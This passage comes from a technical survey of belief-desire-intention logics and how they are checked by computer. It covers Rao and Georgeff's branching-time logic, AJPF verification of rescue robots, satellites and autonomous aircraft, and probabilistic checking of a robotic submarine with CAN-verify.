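The branching trees also solve the Little Nell problem. A rescuer intends to save a girl in mortal danger, is confident of success, and so believes that she will be safe. The rescuer then concludes that she does not need saving. If each world has only one future, a careless formalisation permits this reasoning. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, the rescuer believes only that there is a branch on which the girl is safe. That belief is not a reason to drop the intention under any of the three strategies.

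### Intending a filling without intending the pain

A patient intends to have a tooth filled and believes that a filling always hurts. Few people would say that she intends to be in pain, since she would be delighted if the filling turned out to be painless. A logic of intention should therefore allow all of the following to be true together:

I AF filled ∧ B AG(filled → pain) ∧ ¬I AF pain

In Cohen and Levesque's logic, every preferred world is one that the patient believes possible. Because she believes that the filling will hurt, she has pain in every preferred world that contains a filling. Cohen and Levesque rely on persistence to keep the pain from counting as an intention. Rao and Georgeff object that this works only if she later stops believing that the filling will hurt.

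Strong realism solves the problem differently. Every belief world must have a pruned copy among the goal worlds, and every goal world must have one among the intention worlds, but there may also be intention worlds that are not copies of anything. Suppose the patient believes that she can either go to the dentist, with a filling and pain, or stay at home, with neither. One of her intention worlds is a pruned copy that keeps only the visit to the dentist. In another, she has the filling without pain. She intends the filling because she has it in both worlds, but she does not intend the pain because she has it in only one. She still believes that the filling will hurt, so she can plan to take a painkiller with her.

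Oddly, this solution relies on a painless world that the patient believes is impossible. The axioms don't determine when to include such a world. If the modeller leaves it out, the patient intends to suffer, yet both models satisfy the axioms. Whether a robot that knowingly causes harm also intends that harm would therefore depend on which worlds the modeller included. The safety rule of Fisher, Dennis and Webster doesn't depend on this choice, because it applies whether or not the agent intends the harm.

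The solution also depends on the link between fillings and pain being a belief. Rao and Georgeff's agents intend every logical truth and every consequence of their intentions, and their beliefs have the same problem, known as logical omniscience. If a designer makes "filled → pain" true in every world of the model, as someone might do with a law of physics, no world has a filling without pain, so the patient again intends the pain. The robot at the dock also intends that the door be either open or shut, although it has no influence over that. Rao and Georgeff mention that giving up axiom K and the necessitation rule would partly solve the problem, but they keep the standard approach.

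### Checking the logic by computer

The 1991 paper contains no algorithms. In *A Model-Theoretic Approach to the Verification of Situated Reasoning Systems*, Rao and Georgeff (1993) reported that model checking takes linear time for one logic of this kind and polynomial time for another. In *On the Model-Checking of Branching-time Temporal Logic with BDI Modalities*, La Torre and Parlato (2020) point out that the polynomial method allows each world only finitely many moments, which is enough for a single decision but not for a robot that might wait at a door forever.

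In *Decision procedures for BDI logics*, Rao and Georgeff (1998) gave complete sets of axioms for a family of BDI logics and procedures that test whether a formula is satisfiable by trying to construct a model of it step by step. These procedures are no more complex than those for the temporal logic alone, but they may still be too slow. Bulling and Hindriks judged some well-known agent logics too complex to use in practice and looked for less complex fragments.

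La Torre and Parlato removed the restriction to finitely many moments by describing each world as a transition system, a finite graph, like the delivery robot's, that unfolds into an infinite tree. Their example is a household robot that can fetch a beer or open the front door. It does not know whether there is beer in the refrigerator or a person at the door, so the model has four belief worlds. A separate finite automaton reads the sequence of events and determines which worlds are compatible with the robot's beliefs. When the doorbell rings, only the two worlds with a visitor remain. After the robot opens the door, it is again unsure whether anyone is there. If it returns from the refrigerator empty-handed, it believes from then on that there is no beer, because nobody in the model delivers any.

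To evaluate a belief, the checker must compare different worlds at the same moment, so it tracks the state each world has reached after the same events. It combines all the graphs and automata into one large graph, then labels the states as an ordinary CTL checker would. With n worlds of at most χ states each, and automata of at most η states, the combined graph has on the order of n · χⁿ · η³ states. This number grows exponentially with the number of worlds, and twenty unknown yes-or-no facts already produce about a million worlds.

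La Torre and Parlato prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete. A computer can solve it using polynomial memory, but probably not in polynomial time. Model checking for plain CTL takes only polynomial time, so belief, desire and intention add to the difficulty here. Their prototype handled a few small variants of the beer example in under a second each.

One of their sample properties is that whenever the robot believes there is a beer in the refrigerator, it can eventually bring it back. This holds vacuously in their model, because no event eliminates the worlds without beer and so the robot never believes that there is one. They list a stronger property, that the robot can "always" bring the beer back, as an example of one that fails, but with the belief relation they describe, it also holds vacuously. Requirements of the form "whenever the agent believes p" need a second check that the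 agent sometimes believes p.

Cao (2025), in *A Complete Mental Temporal Logic for Intelligent Agents*, adds belief, preference and intention to CTL to form BPICTL. The paper gives a complete set of axioms, proves that satisfiability is decidable, and presents a model-checking algorithm. BPICTL drops axiom K for intention, much as Rao and Georgeff had suggested. Instead of using intention arrows, it gives each state a list of the propositions the agent intends there. An agent that intends φ need not intend what follows from φ, but it must intend anything it believes equivalent to φ: (B(φ ↔ ψ) ∧ I φ) → I ψ.

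This seems to suit the dentist's patient, who believes that fillings cause pain but not that all pain comes from fillings. In combination with two of Cao's other conditions, however, the axiom makes it impossible for an agent to intend anything. The conditions are that an agent believes what it intends to be false at present, I φ → B ¬φ, and believes that it can come true, I φ → B EF φ. The contradiction takes four steps:

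1. Suppose that the robot intends to be at the office. It then believes that it is not there now.
2. It also believes that 0 = 1 is false. Since it believes both statements false, it believes that they are equivalent.
3. By the axiom on equivalence, it intends that 0 = 1.
4. It must then believe that 0 = 1 can come true, which no agent in the logic can believe.

The same argument works for any other intention. In the paper's only example model, the agent has no intentions. Completeness and decidability are therefore of little use to someone who wants to verify what a robot intends. A natural repair would be to apply the axiom only when the agent believes that φ and ψ are equivalent now and at all future times, B AG(φ ↔ ψ), but the proofs would then need checking again.

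### Probability and clock time

Rao and Georgeff's 1991 logic can state Fisher's requirement except for its two numbers:

AG(asked → AF(B requested ∧ I AF reply))

The logic can express that whenever someone asks, the robot will at some point believe that it has received a request and intend to reply, but it cannot set a deadline such as 30 seconds. A "next" operator can count steps, but each step is one event, however long it takes. Rao and Georgeff mention an earlier version with an explicit notion of time, and later logics attach dates to intentions.

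They did include probabilities in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, also from 1991, which uses the operator PROB for the agent's degree of belief and adds PAYOFF for how much it values an outcome. The example is Phil, a politician who can keep a safe seat in the House of Representatives, with a payoff of 200, or run for the Senate, with a payoff of 300 if he wins and 100 if he loses. He can also commission an opinion poll first, and he gives a favourable result a probability of 0.42.

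If Phil chooses the plan with the best worst case, he intends to stay in the House whatever happens. If he maximises expected value, he intends to take the poll, then run for the Senate if it is favourable and stay in the House otherwise. With these payoffs, running is the better choice only if his chance of winning is above one half. The paper proves that the plan Phil selects from his decision tree becomes an intention in the corresponding possible worlds. An existing intention also limits the decision, as Bratman had argued. If Phil already intended to run for the Senate, the tree would not contain the House as an option.

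This version of the logic no longer solves the dentist problem, because it requires every goal world to be a pruned copy of a belief world and every intention world to be a pruned copy of a goal world, as well as the reverse. If a filling is followed by pain in all the patient's belief worlds, it is also followed by pain in all her intention worlds, so she intends the pain. The authors call these conditions very strong and refer to their other papers for ways to relax them.

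PROB can express Fisher's 80% as a degree of belief but not as a frequency. Rao and Georgeff use the branches of a tree to represent the agent's choices and the differences between trees to represent all uncertainty, so the branches have no probabilities.

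## Aircraft, satellites and rescue robots checked for belief and intention

To apply any of these logics to a robot, someone has to build a model of the robot and decide which worlds it regards as possible. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), a model checker for BDI agents by Dennis, Fisher and their collaborators, instead runs the agent's own program and reads the agent's beliefs and intentions from memory, so no one has to build a model of the agent by hand.

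### Running a program in every possible way

The agents in these studies are programs in Gwendolen, a BDI language in which each plan has a trigger, a guard and a body. Two of the plans for a robot that searches rubble for survivors are:

```
+!leave : {B at(X,Y), B human(X,Y)} <- +found;
+!leave : {B area_empty}            <- +leave;
```

The trigger, +!leave, is the arrival of the goal of being able to leave the area. The guard in braces is a condition on the robot's beliefs. Under the first plan, a robot that believes there is a human in its square adds "found" to its beliefs. Under the second, a robot that believes the area is empty adds the belief that it can leave.

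The Gwendolen interpreter is a Java program. AJPF extends Java PathFinder, which checks Java programs by running them on a special virtual machine. When a program makes a random choice, Java PathFinder follows one outcome, then goes back and follows each of the others, whereas an ordinary machine follows only one.

AJPF uses this ability to represent the outside world. The verifier replaces the sensors with a short piece of Java that gives the agent a random set of perceptions, and AJPF then tries every set. Dennis's 2022 paper *Verifying autonomous systems*, which has the same title as the 2013 article, gives a small example. An agent has one plan for stopping at obstacles and another for following paths, so AJPF tries four cases: obstacle, path, both or neither. If the programmer has given the path plan priority, the agent keeps driving when it perceives both. Dennis says that mistakes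 like this, in which a program mishandles several events at once, are typical of those the method finds.

In *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers*, Dennis and colleagues explain how AJPF tests a formula:

1. It lists the elementary statements in the formula, such as "the robot believes it has found someone".
2. Each time the interpreter completes a step, it looks up which of these statements are true.
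3. It records the answers as labels on a numbered state in a graph, with an arrow from the state before.
4. It searches the graph for a run that violates the formula, and returns any such run as a counterexample.

The graph is a Kripke structure like the delivery robot's four-state graph. Its only relation is the passage of time, so it has no belief arrows, and "B found" is a label on a state, just as "shut" was.

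### Belief as a look-up

AJPF's requirement language combines LTL with five operators. Since G stands for goals here, "always" is □ and "eventually" is ◊.

| Operator | True when |
|---|---|
| B f | f follows from the agent's belief base |
| G f | f is among the agent's goals |
| I f | f is a goal, and the agent has selected a plan for it |
| A f | f was the agent's action and the last to change the environment |
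| P f | f is there to be perceived in the environment |

The language has no "next" operator, partly because it is unclear what should count as one step of a BDI program.

"Follows from" means whatever the programming language can derive. Gwendolen programs may contain belief rules, and the rescue robot has one that makes "area_empty" true if the robot believes every square is empty. Once the robot has recorded every square as empty, B area_empty is true although nobody stored that fact. The delivery robot could have a similar rule that it will be late if the door is shut. An agent therefore believes only the consequences that its programmer wrote rules for.

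This avoids several problems with possible worlds. Nobody has to choose the worlds, and the agent does not automatically believe every logical truth. The dentist's patient would intend the filling without intending the pain, because "filled" is on her list of goals and "pain" is not. The proof also applies to the program that will control the robot, which matters to a certifier.

Because f must be a single fact, a designer cannot write that one robot believes that another believes something, that a robot believes it will arrive eventually, or that it is 80% sure. The grammar even excludes B ¬f, the belief that f is false. Dennis and colleagues argue for checking □B¬bad, that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening, but in their tests they give AJPF the formula □¬B bad, that the agent never believes something bad is happening. An agent with no beliefs satisfies □¬B bad but fails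 □B¬bad. In their work on satellites and rescue robots, Dennis and colleagues say they hope to extend some of these operators to a full logic.

### Searching for survivors

The rescue robot explores a grid of squares and detects a person only when both are in the same square. Its designers wanted to be sure that it does not give up early:

□(B can_leave → (B found ∨ B area_empty))

AJPF proved this by varying only one perception, whether the robot sees a human. A robot that overlooks someone under the rubble still satisfies the formula, because it believes the area is empty.

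AJPF also proved that if a robot never believes it sees a human, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. The language can't express "every square" directly, so on a three-by-three grid this part of the property is a conjunction of nine statements, one for each square.

To get from the robot's beliefs to an actual rescue, Dennis and colleagues added three explicit assumptions: the robot believes it sees a human exactly when one is in its square, it believes it is in a square exactly when it is there, and the human stays still. From these and the result about visiting every square, they used a separate theorem prover to derive that the robot eventually finds the human. The proof fails if the human may move, because the two might never be in the same square at the same time.

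A second robot lifts the rubble once the searcher has sent it a message. The researchers checked each robot separately and then combined the results, with the extra assumption that messages arrive. This keeps each search small. In one version, the lifter continues until its sensors report that the person is clear. Nobody can prove that this will happen, since the rubble may never clear, but AJPF did prove that the lifter tries:

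B human(x,y) → ◊(I free(human) ∨ B free(human))

If the lifter believes there is a human at a given position, it eventually either intends to free that person or believes the person is free. Like Fisher's 30-second requirement, this property goes from a belief to an intention, but it has no deadline or probability.

### A satellite that tries to return to its path

A satellite in low Earth orbit circles the planet in about 90 minutes and is in view of a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass, so it has to handle many faults on its own. The satellites in this study had to move into formation. Each had thrusters along three axes, with two fuel lines per thruster, and could switch lines if one ruptured.

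No check of the program can show that a satellite always believes it is on its path, because gas from a ruptured fuel line can push it off. *Verifying autonomous systems* reports a proof of something weaker:

□(B ¬on_path → ◊I on_path)

Whenever the satellite believes it has left its path, it eventually intends to return. Since B accepts only single facts, a programmer would have to enter "off the path" as a separate fact or use ¬B on_path. In the article's prose, the satellite forms this goal "as soon as possible", but ◊ allows any delay. Checking whether the sensors notice that the satellite has drifted requires a different kind of analysis. If some thruster faults cannot be repaired, AJPF can still show that eventually the satellite either always believes it is on its path or has told ground control about a problem.

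The satellite program is the best evidence that the method finds real faults, because its programmers had not written it with verification in mind and had already tested it. In simulation, a "gremlin" agent broke hardware at chosen moments, and in a test facility, people could push model satellites off course by hand. Model checking then found errors that these tests had missed. If a message told a satellite to move somewhere else while it was recovering from a leak, it could try to go to two places at once. The program also had no plan for learning of a broken thruster after it had already abandoned the manoeuvre, or for a thruster that broke again after a repair. The programmers added the missing plans. These faults appear only when two pieces of news arrive in a particular order, and model checking finds them because it tries every order.

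### Three rules of the air

Regulators want an unmanned aircraft to behave at least as well as one with a pilot. Fisher, Dennis and Webster took three rules that human pilots must follow and translated them into formulas about an agent's beliefs:

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| When two aircraft approach head-on and may collide, each turns right | □(B objectIsApproaching → B direction(right)) |
| Near an aerodrome, make all turns to the left unless told otherwise | □((B changeHeading ∧ B nearAerodrome ∧ ¬B toldOtherwise) → ¬B direction(right)) |
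| Do not taxi without permission | □(B taxiing → B taxiClearanceGiven) |

They wrote a Gwendolen agent to fly the aircraft and other agents to simulate its sensors, its navigation and air traffic control. AJPF showed that the flying agent satisfies all three formulas.

None of the formulas contains an intention. They use the agent's belief about its direction to represent its choice of direction, which is reasonable only if the program updates that belief whenever the agent decides to turn. The formulas are also cruder than the rules. For example, the formula for head-on encounters requires the agent to believe that it is heading right in every state where it believes something is approaching, which leaves it no time to react.

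According to the article, this kind of work can expose inconsistencies between the rules, as the first two formulas show. Suppose an aircraft believes that it is turning near an aerodrome, has no special instructions, and is meeting another aircraft head-on. The first formula requires it to believe that its direction is to the right, and the second forbids this. An agent can satisfy both formulas only if it never holds all these beliefs at once. For example, it might stop counting itself as turning for navigation as soon as it starts to evade. A programmer has to decide in advance which rule takes priority, whereas a human pilot would settle the conflict by judgement.

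### From believed danger to forbidden actions

These checks are based on the rule against knowingly causing harm, B(φ → ◊bad) → ¬I φ. AJPF cannot test this rule directly, so the programmer has to work out the consequences beforehand and give the agent a single fact to consult.

The group's adaptive cruise control shows how this works. Here φ is accelerating, and the bad outcome is hitting the car in front. Other researchers, Loos and colleagues, had already used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems with continuous motion, to prove that cars do not collide if each one accelerates only when the gap ahead passes a certain test. The test takes account of both cars' positions, speeds and brakes, and of reaction time. The agent receives the outcome as the belief "safe", and AJPF proved:

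□(A accelerate → B safe)

Together, the two proofs rule out collisions, provided that the agent believes "safe" only when the gap really passes the test. The second proof was useful because the agent also tries to drive at the speed limit, and a more complex version overtakes and follows the UK's rules on lanes. Verification with AJPF showed that these goals never make the agent accelerate or change lane without believing it is safe to do so.

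This formula differs from the general principle in two ways. The principle allows an agent with no opinion about the danger to intend to accelerate, while the cruise-control formula requires the agent to believe that accelerating is safe. This is an improvement because it also covers a driver who doesn't look. However, the formula restricts only what the agent does, so an agent that intends to accelerate into another car but never gets the chance still satisfies it.

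### Handing the model to Spin

AJPF checks usually take minutes or hours, and in extreme cases days. Most of that time is spent building the graph, because a single arrow can require running a lot of Java code, and AJPF builds a new graph for every formula. In 2013 Dennis and colleagues therefore changed AJPF so it could save the graph to a file for other model checkers to search.

The first attempt used Spin, a fast and widely used LTL checker. The test program was a leader agent that assigns positions to four satellites. All six test formulas ended in □¬B bad, and each of the last five added a premise. The first premise was that whenever the leader has told satellite 1 its position, the leader eventually believes that satellite 1 is holding that position.

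| Premises | AJPF alone | AJPF builds the graph | Spin searches it | Total with Spin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 min 25 s | 5 min 17 s | 2 s | 5 min 19 s |
| 1 | 5 min 54 s | 5 min 50 s | 3 s | 5 min 53 s |
| 2 | 7 min 9 s | 6 min 28 s | 4 s | 6 min 32 s |
| 3 | 8 min 50 s | 7 min 34 s | 6 s | 7 min 40 s |
| 4 | 9 min 22 s | 8 min 27 s | 10 s | 8 min 37 s |
| 5 | No result | 8 min 51 s | 22 s | 9 min 13 s |

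Spin saves little time on a single formula, at most about 13%. The larger saving comes from reusing a graph. With one graph that carries all the labels, the six checks would take a little under ten minutes in total, whereas AJPF needed nearly 37 minutes for the first five.

AJPF failed on the sixth formula because it ran out of stack memory. An LTL checker first turns the formula into an automaton, which can grow exponentially with the formula's length, and AJPF could not build this one. Long formulas are hard to avoid with this method because every assumption about the outside world adds a premise.

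Exporting the graph also has drawbacks. AJPF can no longer stop early when a formula allows it, and a certifier has to approve two tools instead of one.

### An aircraft with an unreliable radar

The group also exported graphs to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. To do this, they wrote a Java class that normally picks an outcome at random according to its probability. During verification, the class instead makes AJPF explore every outcome and label each arrow in the graph with its probability. The agent's program needs no changes because the probabilities are all in its simulated environment.

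Their example was the aircraft with the 90% reliable radar. They asked PRISM for the following probability, in which "percept" replaces the percept operator P to avoid confusion with probability:

P=?[□(percept(collision) → ◊A evade)]

The answer was 90%, although the exported model contains two radar readings and the chance that both succeed is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The aircraft has just evaded when the second reading takes place, and A evade stays true until the agent does something else, so the formula counts the second encounter as a success even if the radar misses it.

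In a fuller model, the aircraft also had to take off, communicate with air traffic control and follow a navigation manager's occasional instructions to land or change heading. The probability that a collision would threaten was now 90%, down from 100% in the earlier model. The probability that the aircraft evaded when a collision was perceptible fell to 30%, but the formula counts only the "evade" action. In many of the other cases, the aircraft landed or turned for another reason, which may also have kept it out of danger.

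The formula mentions a percept and an action but no belief, so the results cannot show whether the agent knew about the other aircraft when it landed or turned. A version with belief and intention would be:

P=?[□(percept(collision) → ◊(B collision ∧ I avoid_collision))]

Here "avoid_collision" would have to be a goal in the program, since the operator I applies to goals. The export could handle this formula, because AJPF labels states with beliefs and intentions in the same way as with percepts and actions. One could then check belief, intention and probability together for a real agent program. Two differences from Fisher's requirement would remain.

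One is the position of the probability operator. With P at the front, the number is the chance that the agent responds to every threat on a flight. If it notices each threat with a probability of 0.9, the chance that it notices ten in a row is only about 35%. Fisher's requirement sets a standard for each request, which corresponds to:

AG(percept(collision) → P≥0.8[◊(B collision ∧ I avoid_collision)])

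The exported model would fail this formula trivially, because "collision" becomes true in the same step in which the radar works or fails. If the radar has already failed, the chance of noticing the threat is zero. The modeller would need to add a state in which the other aircraft is present but the radar has not yet reported.

The deadline also differs. PRISM can check that something happens within 30 steps of the Gwendolen interpreter, but these steps have no fixed length in seconds. Depending on who implemented the language, a step may apply one rule or run a whole reasoning cycle.

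### What the agent might perceive

Every yes-or-no perception doubles the number of sets that AJPF has to try each time the agent acts. The satellite results show how quickly the work grows:

| What may happen | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| No thruster fails | 33 | 10 s |
| One particular thruster may fail | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| Any of the three may fail | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |

The comparison is rough because the formulas in the three rows differ. When the researchers tried to prove that the satellite reaches its position even if any thruster may fail, the automaton for the formula became too large, so they limited the proof to the case of one thruster. Probabilistic checkers handle far larger models, but each state in those models is a short list of numbers, while a state in AJPF is a snapshot of a running Java program.

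A verifier can save time by assuming that some combinations of perceptions never occur. Dennis's 2022 paper tests this on the cruise control, which has four possible perceptions: the gap is safe, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. With all 16 combinations allowed, one proof took 32 minutes and 4,906 states. When Dennis assumed that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe, the same proof took just over 8 minutes and 1,677 states.

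If an assumption like this is wrong, the proof may not apply to the real car. Dennis and her collaborators therefore write the assumptions in a notation that they can use to generate both the simulated environment for AJPF and a monitor that runs in the vehicle. To test this, they removed the part of the program that stops the driver from accelerating dangerously. The weakened program still passed under the assumptions but failed when every combination was possible. In a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at will, the monitor correctly detected that an assumption no longer held. The car's designers must decide what it does after such a warning, and they might have it hand control to a person or enter a fail-safe mode.

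Trying "every combination" also involves assumptions. In the satellite study, perceptions could change only when the agent acted, as if its reasoning took no time, so the search did not cover changes that occur while the agent is deliberating. The researchers compiled the list of possible perceptions by hand from the program code, and they left out corrupted messages and messages from unknown agents. AJPF never tries a perception that is missing from the list, and the proof does not show that it is missing.

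### AJPF in recent years

AJPF remains in use, and its developers describe development as active. They released version 7 of the package that contains it, *The MCAPL Framework* (2024), in July 2024. The package also supports other agent languages, including GOAL. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) describes this line of work as the first comprehensive approach to verifying BDI programs, but points out that neither it nor several later approaches discuss how to handle agents with many goals.

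The most recent application shows what AJPF can contribute to a working robot. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, built a safety system for a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear waste stores. Ordinary navigation software drives the robot, and nobody has verified it. A separate Gwendolen agent watches the laser scanner and stops the robot if an obstacle comes within 5 centimetres. The agent has a single plan:

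```
+too_close : {True} <- stop_moving, +stopped;
```

The safety requirement was that the robot must stop immediately. Since AJPF cannot express "next" or a time limit, the researchers checked □(B too_close → ◊B stopped), which means only that whenever the agent believes an obstacle is too close, it will at some point believe that it has stopped. The plan adds this second belief straight after sending the stop command, so the formula would hold even if the brakes had failed. To check the link between the command and the wheels, the researchers modelled the connecting software in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They proved that after a request to stop, the model passes on only commands for zero speed. They also tested the robot in a simulated waste store and a laboratory, where it stopped every time an obstacle came too close.

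The simulated environment printed in the paper raises a further doubt about the AJPF result. It supplies the perception "stopped" at random but never supplies "too_close". If the check used this environment as printed, the agent never believed that it was too close to anything, and the formula held vacuously, like La Torre and Parlato's formula about the beer. The agent has only one plan of two steps, so a reader can see that it would have passed a proper check, but nobody could see this by reading a larger program.

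Benjumea and colleagues note that AJPF does not support probabilities or explicit timing, and that Gwendolen has relatively few users. They chose Gwendolen mainly because it comes with a model checker. To handle timing and prob:abilities, researchers have gone outside AJPF, using a timed-automaton checker for the deadlines of vehicle platoons and different agent languages for degrees of belief.

A proof in AJPF also applies only to the program it examined. In *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020) consider a Mars rover that replaces an action when its hardware wears out and adjusts its plans to match. They assume that such an agent needs verifying again after each change, and they hope to find conditions under which it does not. If verification took an hour and the rover adapted every few minutes, the method would be usable only when those conditions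 held.

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes another use for an agent's explicit beliefs, which is to explain a robot's decisions. The design, which had not yet been built, sends all of the robot's information through a BDI agent and a component that answers questions. It confines machine learning to narrower tasks such as recognising images. If a rover in a nuclear waste store goes to waypoint C instead of B, its operator can ask why, and the answer comes from the belief that triggered the change of plan, such as the belief that there is an obstacle on the way to B. An inspector can also ask why the rover cannot go to a point beside a waste drum. The agent then tests the instruction without moving the rover and reports which rule blocks it.

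One proposal is to use Gwendolen and AJPF to verify the agent's decisions. A trial run and AJPF would complement each other. The trial run shows the inspector what the agent would decide in one situation, in words that need no training in logic, while AJPF covers every situation that the verifier's list of perceptions can produce.

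## A robotic submarine with uncertain beliefs

A Gwendolen agent either believes a fact or does not, but a camera in murky water gives less definite information. A dark line on the seabed may be a pipeline, and a second look may make that seem more or less likely. In *Modelling and verifying BDI agents under uncertainty*, Archibald, Sevegnani and Xu (2025) verify agents whose beliefs rest on evidence of varying strength. Their main example is a robotic submarine that has to find a pipeline, survey it and report to its human operators.

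The submarine's program is written in the Conceptual Agent Notation (CAN), a BDI language whose plans have the same three parts as Gwendolen's. A CAN agent can alternate between several intentions. If one plan for an event gets stuck, the agent tries another.

### Evidence for and against

For each atom, an elementary statement such as "pipe_found", the agent stores two integers. The first measures the evidence for the atom and the second the evidence against it. The agent believes the atom if the first is larger and its negation if the second is larger. If they are equal, it believes neither. The submarine starts with these values:

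| Atom | For | Against | The submarine believes that |
|---|---|---|---|
| thruster_functional | 3 | 1 | the thruster works |
| pipe_found | 0 | 3 | it has not found the pipe |
| report_sent | 0 | 2 | it has not sent the report |

The agent adds the strength of new information to one of a belief's two integers. A sighting of strength 5 changes pipe_found from (0, 3) to (5, 3), so the submarine now believes it has found the pipe. The order of the readings does not affect the totals. Only the difference between the two integers affects what the agent does, so it is as undecided at (3, 3) as at (0, 0).

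The pairs come from *Managing Different Sources of Uncertainty in a BDI Framework*, by Bauters, McAreavey and colleagues. Their framework gives each possible world an integer for how plausible the agent finds it. The agent believes whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds, as if its belief arrows led only to those worlds. The pairs store these integers compactly, because a world's score is the sum of the evidence for everything true in it. At the start of the mission, the world in which the thruster works, the pipe has not been found and the report is unsent scores 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, more than any of the other seven. If pipe_found stood at (3, 3), two worlds would tie for the highest score, one with the pipe found and one without, and the submarine would have no belief about whether the pipe had been found.

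With thirty atoms there are more than a billion worlds, but the submarine stores only sixty integers. This works only if each piece of information concerns a single atom, so the submarine cannot record that the dark line is either a pipe or a cable. Bauters and colleagues also have a method for such compound information, but working out how plausible a statement is then becomes NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

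Unlike probabilities, the integers have no upper limit and need not add up to a fixed total. With evidence pairs, an agent that believes two statements also always believes their conjunction. This can fail if an agent instead believes whatever has a probability above one half. If p and q are independent and each has probability 0.6, the agent believes each of them but not "p and q", whose probability is 0.36.

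### Leaving the agent's choices open

CAN does not specify which event the agent handles first, which intention it advances next, or which of several applicable plans it selects. Implementations usually make these choices by a fixed rule. Xu, Archibald and Sevegnani (2025) note in *CAN-Verify* that Gwendolen always selects the first applicable plan, whereas the definitions of BDI languages usually allow any of them.

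In *Probabilistic BDI Agents*, Archibald, Calder and colleagues gave actions in CAN probabilistic outcomes, but a programmer still had to fix how the agent made these choices, for example by taking intentions in turn. *Quantitative Verification and Strategy Synthesis for BDI Agents*, from the same group, left the choices open, which turned CAN into an MDP. Beliefs were still either true or false until the 2025 paper added the evidence pairs.

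A state of the MDP consists of the events waiting for attention, the evidence pairs and the partly completed intentions. The definition of CAN is a list of rules for the steps an agent may take. Where a rule conceals a choice, the researchers replace it with several numbered rules. "Select a plan" becomes "select plan 2", "select plan 3" and so on, and each of these is one option in the MDP, with a certain outcome. Probability enters when the agent acts:

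```
scan_high : true <- [(pipe_found, 5) -> 0.9, (not pipe_found, 1) -> 0.1]
```

The submarine can perform this scan under any conditions. With probability 0.9, the scan adds 5 to the evidence that it has found the pipe, and with probability 0.1 it adds 1 to the evidence that it has not.

### From program to model checker

To generate all the states, the researchers translate the program into bigraphs, a notation devised by the computer scientist Robin Milner. A bigraph is a diagram of boxes that can be nested and linked. The belief base is a box containing a box for pipe_found, which contains one box for each of the two integers. Rewriting rules replace one arrangement of boxes with another. For example, one rule puts a token marked T into an atom's box if the evidence for the atom exceeds the evidence against it. Rules can have weights, so if two rules with weights 3 and 1 both apply,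 the first has a 75% chance of being applied.

Archibald, Calder and colleagues had chosen this notation in *Modelling and Verifying BDI Agents with Bigraphs* because it could represent the whole of CAN, including its recovery from failed plans. Other researchers had simplified BDI languages to fit existing verification tools. A program called BigraphER applies the rules in every possible way and writes out the resulting MDP, labelling each state with the patterns found in it, such as a T in the box for pipe_found. PRISM then calculates the probabilities. Dennis and colleagues exported graphs from AJPF to the same checker.

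A tool called CAN-verify automates all these steps, so programmers never have to see a bigraph. It reports mistakes such as an event with no plan, and calculates the highest and lowest probability that the agent completes its task. Programmers can also type a question in English, such as "What is the maximum probability that eventually the belief pipe_found holds", which the tool turns into the formula Pmax=?[F pipe_found]. The wording must exactly match one of a few sentence patterns.

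AJPF checks the program that will run on the robot, while CAN-verify checks what the definition of CAN allows that program to do. CAN-verify's results therefore cover every order in which an interpreter might make its choices, but someone still has to ensure that the interpreter on the real submarine follows the definition. CAN-verify also records the outcomes of actions but cannot perform them.

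### The pipeline mission by hand

The submarine scans for the pipe, surveys it and reports, and can do each of these at three depths. In the paper, "low" means far above the seabed and "high" means close to it. Close to the seabed, the camera detects the pipe more reliably, but seaweed is more likely to jam the thruster. Reports get through more often when the submarine is far above the seabed.

| Depth | Scan detects the pipe | Strength of the sighting | Thruster survives the survey | Report gets through |
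|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.4 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Medium | 0.6 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| High | 0.9 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The submarine will survey only if it believes it has found the pipe, and will report only if it also believes its thruster works. Its best strategy is to scan at high depth and survey at low depth:

1. With probability 0.9, the high scan detects the pipe. The evidence becomes (5, 3), and the submarine can begin its survey.
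2. With probability 0.9, the low survey leaves the thruster working, and the evidence for this rises to (6, 1). Otherwise it becomes (3, 8), and the submarine believes that the thruster has failed.
3. If it still trusts its thruster, the submarine sends a report from any depth, which completes the mission.

The probability of success is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the maximum that PRISM found.

The minimum probability of success is 0. Archibald and colleagues suggest that the submarine may have scanned from too far above the seabed and missed the pipe. That cannot be the whole explanation, because even a low scan detects the pipe 40% of the time. If detection were enough, the worst combination, a low scan followed by a high survey, would succeed with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. But a sighting from low depth has strength 3, and the submarine started with evidence of 3 against. The pair becomes (3,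 3), so the submarine does not believe it has found the pipe, and no survey plan applies. The mission therefore fails after a low scan even when the camera detects the pipe. If the programmer had given that sighting a strength of 4, the minimum would be 0.24.

CAN's recovery from failed plans does not help here, because the scan ran to its end and the agent treats finding the pipe as done, whatever it now believes. A programmer could instead use CAN's declarative goals to make the submarine scan until it believes it has found the pipe. But each miss at low or high depth adds 1 to the evidence against, so the integers could grow without limit, leaving the checker with an MDP that has infinitely many states. The researchers already exclude plans that call themselves, to avoid infinite models.

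This submarine fails the requirement P≥0.8[F success] because, although its best strategy reaches 0.81, other strategies fall below 0.8. The designer can fix this by deleting plans. If only the plans to scan high, survey low and report low remain, the submarine cannot choose a worse strategy, and its probability of success is 0.81. PRISM can supply the best strategy, but CAN-verify does not yet show it to the programmer, because someone first has to translate the states from bigraphs back into beliefs and intentions.

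The tool can also repeat an analysis with different initial beliefs. In the paper's second set of beliefs, the evidence about the thruster is (3, 4). The submarine therefore believes that its thruster is broken, so the only plan for the mission does not apply and even the maximum probability of success is 0.

### Completing the mission and believing that it went well

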